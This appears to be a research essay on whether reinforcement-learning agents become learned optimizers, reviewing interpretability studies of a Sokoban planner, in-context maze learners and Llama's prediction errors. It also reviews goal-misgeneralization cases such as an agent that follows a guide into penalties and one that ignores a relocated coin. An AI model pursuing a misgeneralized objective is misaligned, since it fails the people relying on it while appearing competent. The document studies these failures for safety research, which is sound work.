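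Take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule involves an integral over every possible bias, but the probability of another head comes out as

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After three heads and one tail, the formula gives 4/6. A network that counts heads and tails and applies the formula gives the Bayesian answer without evaluating any particular value of the coin's bias. This is the best-supported reading of the small networks whose internals Mikulik and colleagues examined, since the networks' memories contained the right statistics. Such an agent learns in the full sense of the first claim, but the search for a good policy took place during training.

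### Sharkey's argument

Three weeks after the AdA paper appeared, Lee Sharkey made a broader case in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) (Conjecture is an AI safety company). It cites AdA as an example of fast adaptation by such agents. Sharkey names four conditions for inner learning:

- observations that correlate with reward
- observations that correlate with the agent's past actions
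- a memory that persists over time
- training on a distribution of tasks

Sharkey argues that most reinforcement learning already meets these conditions. Agents usually see what their actions do and whether they are getting closer to a reward. Useful agents need memory because they can't see everything at once, and even an agent without memory can leave traces in its environment and read them later. Even a single maze meets the fourth condition, a distribution of tasks, if the agent starts from random positions.

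The first three conditions are common, but having a memory is not enough to make an agent adapt. The plain GRU in XLand 2.0 had a memory and failed to adapt, and the transformer agent in Alchemy also largely failed. The four conditions make inner learning possible and useful, but they don't guarantee that training will produce it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition, and Sharkey admits that the maze example is somewhat pedantic. An agent that can see where it is in a familiar maze needs no memory to cope with a random start, because it has nothing to find out. Varied tasks create pressure to learn only if they differ in something hidden that the agent can discover in time to use it. The language models trained on single trials of five games had varied tasks and a context containing the current game so far, yet they did not learn across trials. "Almost every" is therefore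 too strong, unless "learning" includes any response to an earlier observation.

Sharkey doesn't regard inner learning as dangerous in itself and worries more about planning. The post gives three reasons to expect planning in larger agents: some agents already behaved as though they planned, the human prefrontal cortex plans and may learn in a similar way, and the ideal policy is structured like planning. Sharkey finds the last reason the most convincing. The post's formula for that policy takes each action's chance of being the best one in each possible task, weights it by the task's probability, and sums over the tasks. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns the same policy.

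An agent could approximate this sum by planning. It would simulate a few likely versions of the task, find the best action in each, and choose the action that does best across them.

However, this formula describes posterior sampling, which never gives up reward purely to gain information. The ideal for an agent trained on reward is the Bayes-optimal policy, which also takes into account what the agent will know after each action. Including these future beliefs makes the calculation more like planning.

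The argument is weakest where it moves from the formula to the procedure, because a formula for the best output doesn't determine how a network computes it, as the coin example shows. Conjecture concedes in its post's footnote that a network might learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once instead of working through the terms one after another. So the argument gives a reason to look for planning in such agents, but no evidence that they plan.

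### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sharkey also wanted someone to look inside the agents that seemed to plan. The best known plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network, called DRC, is recurrent and runs three times before each move. It has no built-in game model or search procedure.

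In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the activations than from the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

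To find out whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. They then added the probes' directions to the activations so as to erase the short route and suggest the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
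| On the agent's route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The same, with random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| On a box's route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, with random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and comes mainly from examples where the decoded plan starts with an obvious but blocked route and then changes.

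In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan from searching for one in another agent of the same design. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a search generates several candidate plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They could predict box movements about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search explicitly.

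A year later, much the same team read the algorithm from the weights and came to a different view. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found sets of activations that each stand for pushing a box in one direction from a given square. The network builds its plan in stages:

1. It activates short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
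2. It extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The researchers tested a level with two equally good paths and found that both plans stayed active when they cut the connections responsible for the last stage. They found the same main components in four other trained networks. They concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the original network is one.

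The case for the second of the three claims is convincing, because the network develops competing plans and chooses between them. Whether it represents an objective is more debatable. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the activations that represent a path don't record its length. The agent prefers short paths because they connect to a target sooner, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the activations as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. Someone who requires an explicitly represented objective could reply that the network only has a procedure for connecting boxes to targets.

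Sokoban also suits this kind of planning unusually well. The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The whole board is visible and the rules never change, so the agent has nothing hidden to discover and doesn't need to learn from one attempt to the next. The agent shows that reward alone can produce a planner. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

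### Stored answers instead of planning

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internal workings of an agent that learns in context. They trained a three-layer transformer by the Decision-Pretrained method, so its training target was the formula in Sharkey's argument. The transformer received a record of another agent's exploration of a new maze, including the reward's location if that agent had found it, and had to output the best move from a given position.

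The agent learned quickly, often heading straight for the reward after a single example. In over 60% of tests in open grids, it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for random choices. From its behaviour alone, one might well conclude that it planned.

A planner would have to use information about the places between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan found that the transformer paid little attention to its records of those places when choosing a move, and still chose correctly when they blocked its access to them. It did not rely on value estimates either. In the branching mazes, these could be read from its activations only within two or three steps of the reward.

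The transformer had learned a method for each type of maze. In the open grids, it calculated coordinates for each position and the angle to the goal, then moved in that direction. The branching mazes had 127 positions, and the best move was back towards the root in all but the six on the path from the root to the reward. While processing the record, the transformer marked the steps on this path. It then moved towards the reward if its current position was marked, and back towards the root otherwise.

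Fang and Rajan contrast this with earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, that inferred planning from behaviour. Their result supports Sharkey's concession that a network trained towards the Bayesian formula can closely approximate it with shortcuts that suit its tasks. But the marking is a computation about routes, done before the choice, so the result rules out planning at the moment of choice more clearly than planning in general. The network was also small, learned from correct answers, and never had to gather its own evidence.

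AdA could work similarly. When two objects vanish in Wrong Pair Disappears, the network might mark its memory of that moment as something to avoid. In the next trial, seeing either object would retrieve the mark, and AdA would go elsewhere without comparing plans.

### Prediction errors in a language model

Inner learning can also resemble a textbook algorithm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 3 70B a small game in its prompt. The model made two choices per trial, and only the second brought a reward. Over 30 trials, the first seven random, it often learned the best sequence. A version with 8 billion weights stayed at chance.

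Demircan and colleagues then looked for the prediction errors that temporal-difference learning uses to correct its estimates. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into separate features, few of which are active at once. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors of a standard learning algorithm playing the same game. Switching this feature off made the model play worse and less like that algorithm. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its play less like the algorithm's.

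A correlation of 0.58 leaves much unexplained, so the model may compute something only roughly like temporal-difference errors. Still, the intervention shows that the signal matters. This supports the first claim for a model trained to predict text, but leaves the second and third open. In another experiment, similar signals appeared while the model learned which items tend to follow one another in a sequence without rewards, so an internal prediction error is not a sign that a model is seeking reward.

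Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AdA, and outsiders would have difficulty doing one because XLand is not public. The studies of other networks show that training can produce a planner, a set of stored shortcuts, or something close to a standard learning algorithm. AdA's scores don't show which of these it resembles.

### Following a bad guide

The third claim is that an agent can learn the wrong objective even if its designers reward exactly what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was later somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

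*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to AdA. A DeepMind agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It got a positive reward for visiting the right sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it received its past rewards as an input. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order.

The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another, although standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1. It still navigated skilfully. By contrast, turning its camera image upside down left it stuck. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, the agent even repeated a wrong path after its guide had gone.

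The agent's inner learning worked, since it picked up a route from a single demonstration and remembered it. But it learned from the guide and disregarded the reward, although both were in its input. The guide had always been right in training, so the agent had never learned what to do when the guide and the reward conflicted.

This doesn't establish that the agent had "follow the guide" as an internal objective. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. The agent must be capable of the intended task, and its actions must consistently fit some other goal. They say that the definition requires no internal representation of a goal. An agent that sought reward but was certain that guides are always right might have behaved the same way because of a false belief rather than a wrong goal. Hubinger's point about structure also applies here.

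More varied training can prevent such failures. In a simpler game from the same paper, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had played both with and without monsters, and they switched to apples. XLand 2.0 is far more varied than either world, but variety helps only if the things an agent might confuse don't always occur together in training.

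### Goal, reward or habit

AdA's goal input and reward input never conflicted during training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* specifies that the agent receives reward if and only if it satisfies the goal. Training therefore never reinforced following one input over the other in a conflict.

Suppose that a researcher gave AdA the goal of holding a yellow cube but paid it only for holding a black one, over many trials:

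| What mainly guides AdA | Expected behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The stated goal | It keeps holding the yellow cube and earns nothing |
| The reward input | Once it has happened to hold the black cube, it returns to that cube in later trials |
| Learned habits | It does what usually worked in similar worlds, whichever cube that favours |

The known results suggest a mixture of the first and the third. AdA did well on many test tasks in its very first trial. It could hardly have done so without using the stated goal, since the reward input contains nothing useful until the agent has succeeded once. The yellow-cube task shows that a habit can keep overriding the goal through several failures. We lack evidence that AdA pursues the reward input for its own sake. Even if it switched to the black cube, it might be treating the reward as information about what the goal input means.

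Hubinger and colleagues allow for an agent that reads its goal from its input, although such an agent differs from the usual picture of a system with a fixed objective of its own. They describe an objective that "points to" information the system obtains elsewhere, so the network need not store the objective in full. In AdA, this would be a general tendency to bring about whatever the goal input specifies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also uses a broad notion of internally represented goals, which includes learned representations that only play a similar role to an explicit goal. AdA may well have goals by that standard, although the task generator supplies them. To meet the strict 2019 definition of a learned optimizer, it would also have to search for ways to achieve them, and nobody has shown that it does.

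### Whether reinforcement makes models more agentic

Many safety researchers expect reinforcement learning to produce more agentic systems than prediction does, meaning systems that choose actions for their consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for example, traces its concern about misaligned agency to reward maximization. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what its actions bring about, while training on text prediction does not reward a model for influencing the text it will see next.

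The evidence from inside networks is more mixed. The clearest learned planner did come from reinforcement learning, but an error signal of the kind used in reinforcement learning also appeared in a model trained on text, and a transformer trained only to predict good moves found rewards as quickly as a planner might. Goal misgeneralization isn't confined to reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples that included questions about two unknown values before the answer. Gopher then responded with "What's 6?" when prompted with 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

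AdA doesn't settle the matter, because it differs from a language model in its data, environment and inputs as well as its training signal. If it mostly follows a stated goal and its own habits, training on reward did not make it seek reward. A fair test would vary only the training signal. Researchers could train one copy of the Sokoban network on reward and another to predict an expert player's moves, then apply the same probes and interventions to both. If only the first formed competing plans and chose between them, reinforcement would be responsible. If both did, the puzzles would be the more likely cause.
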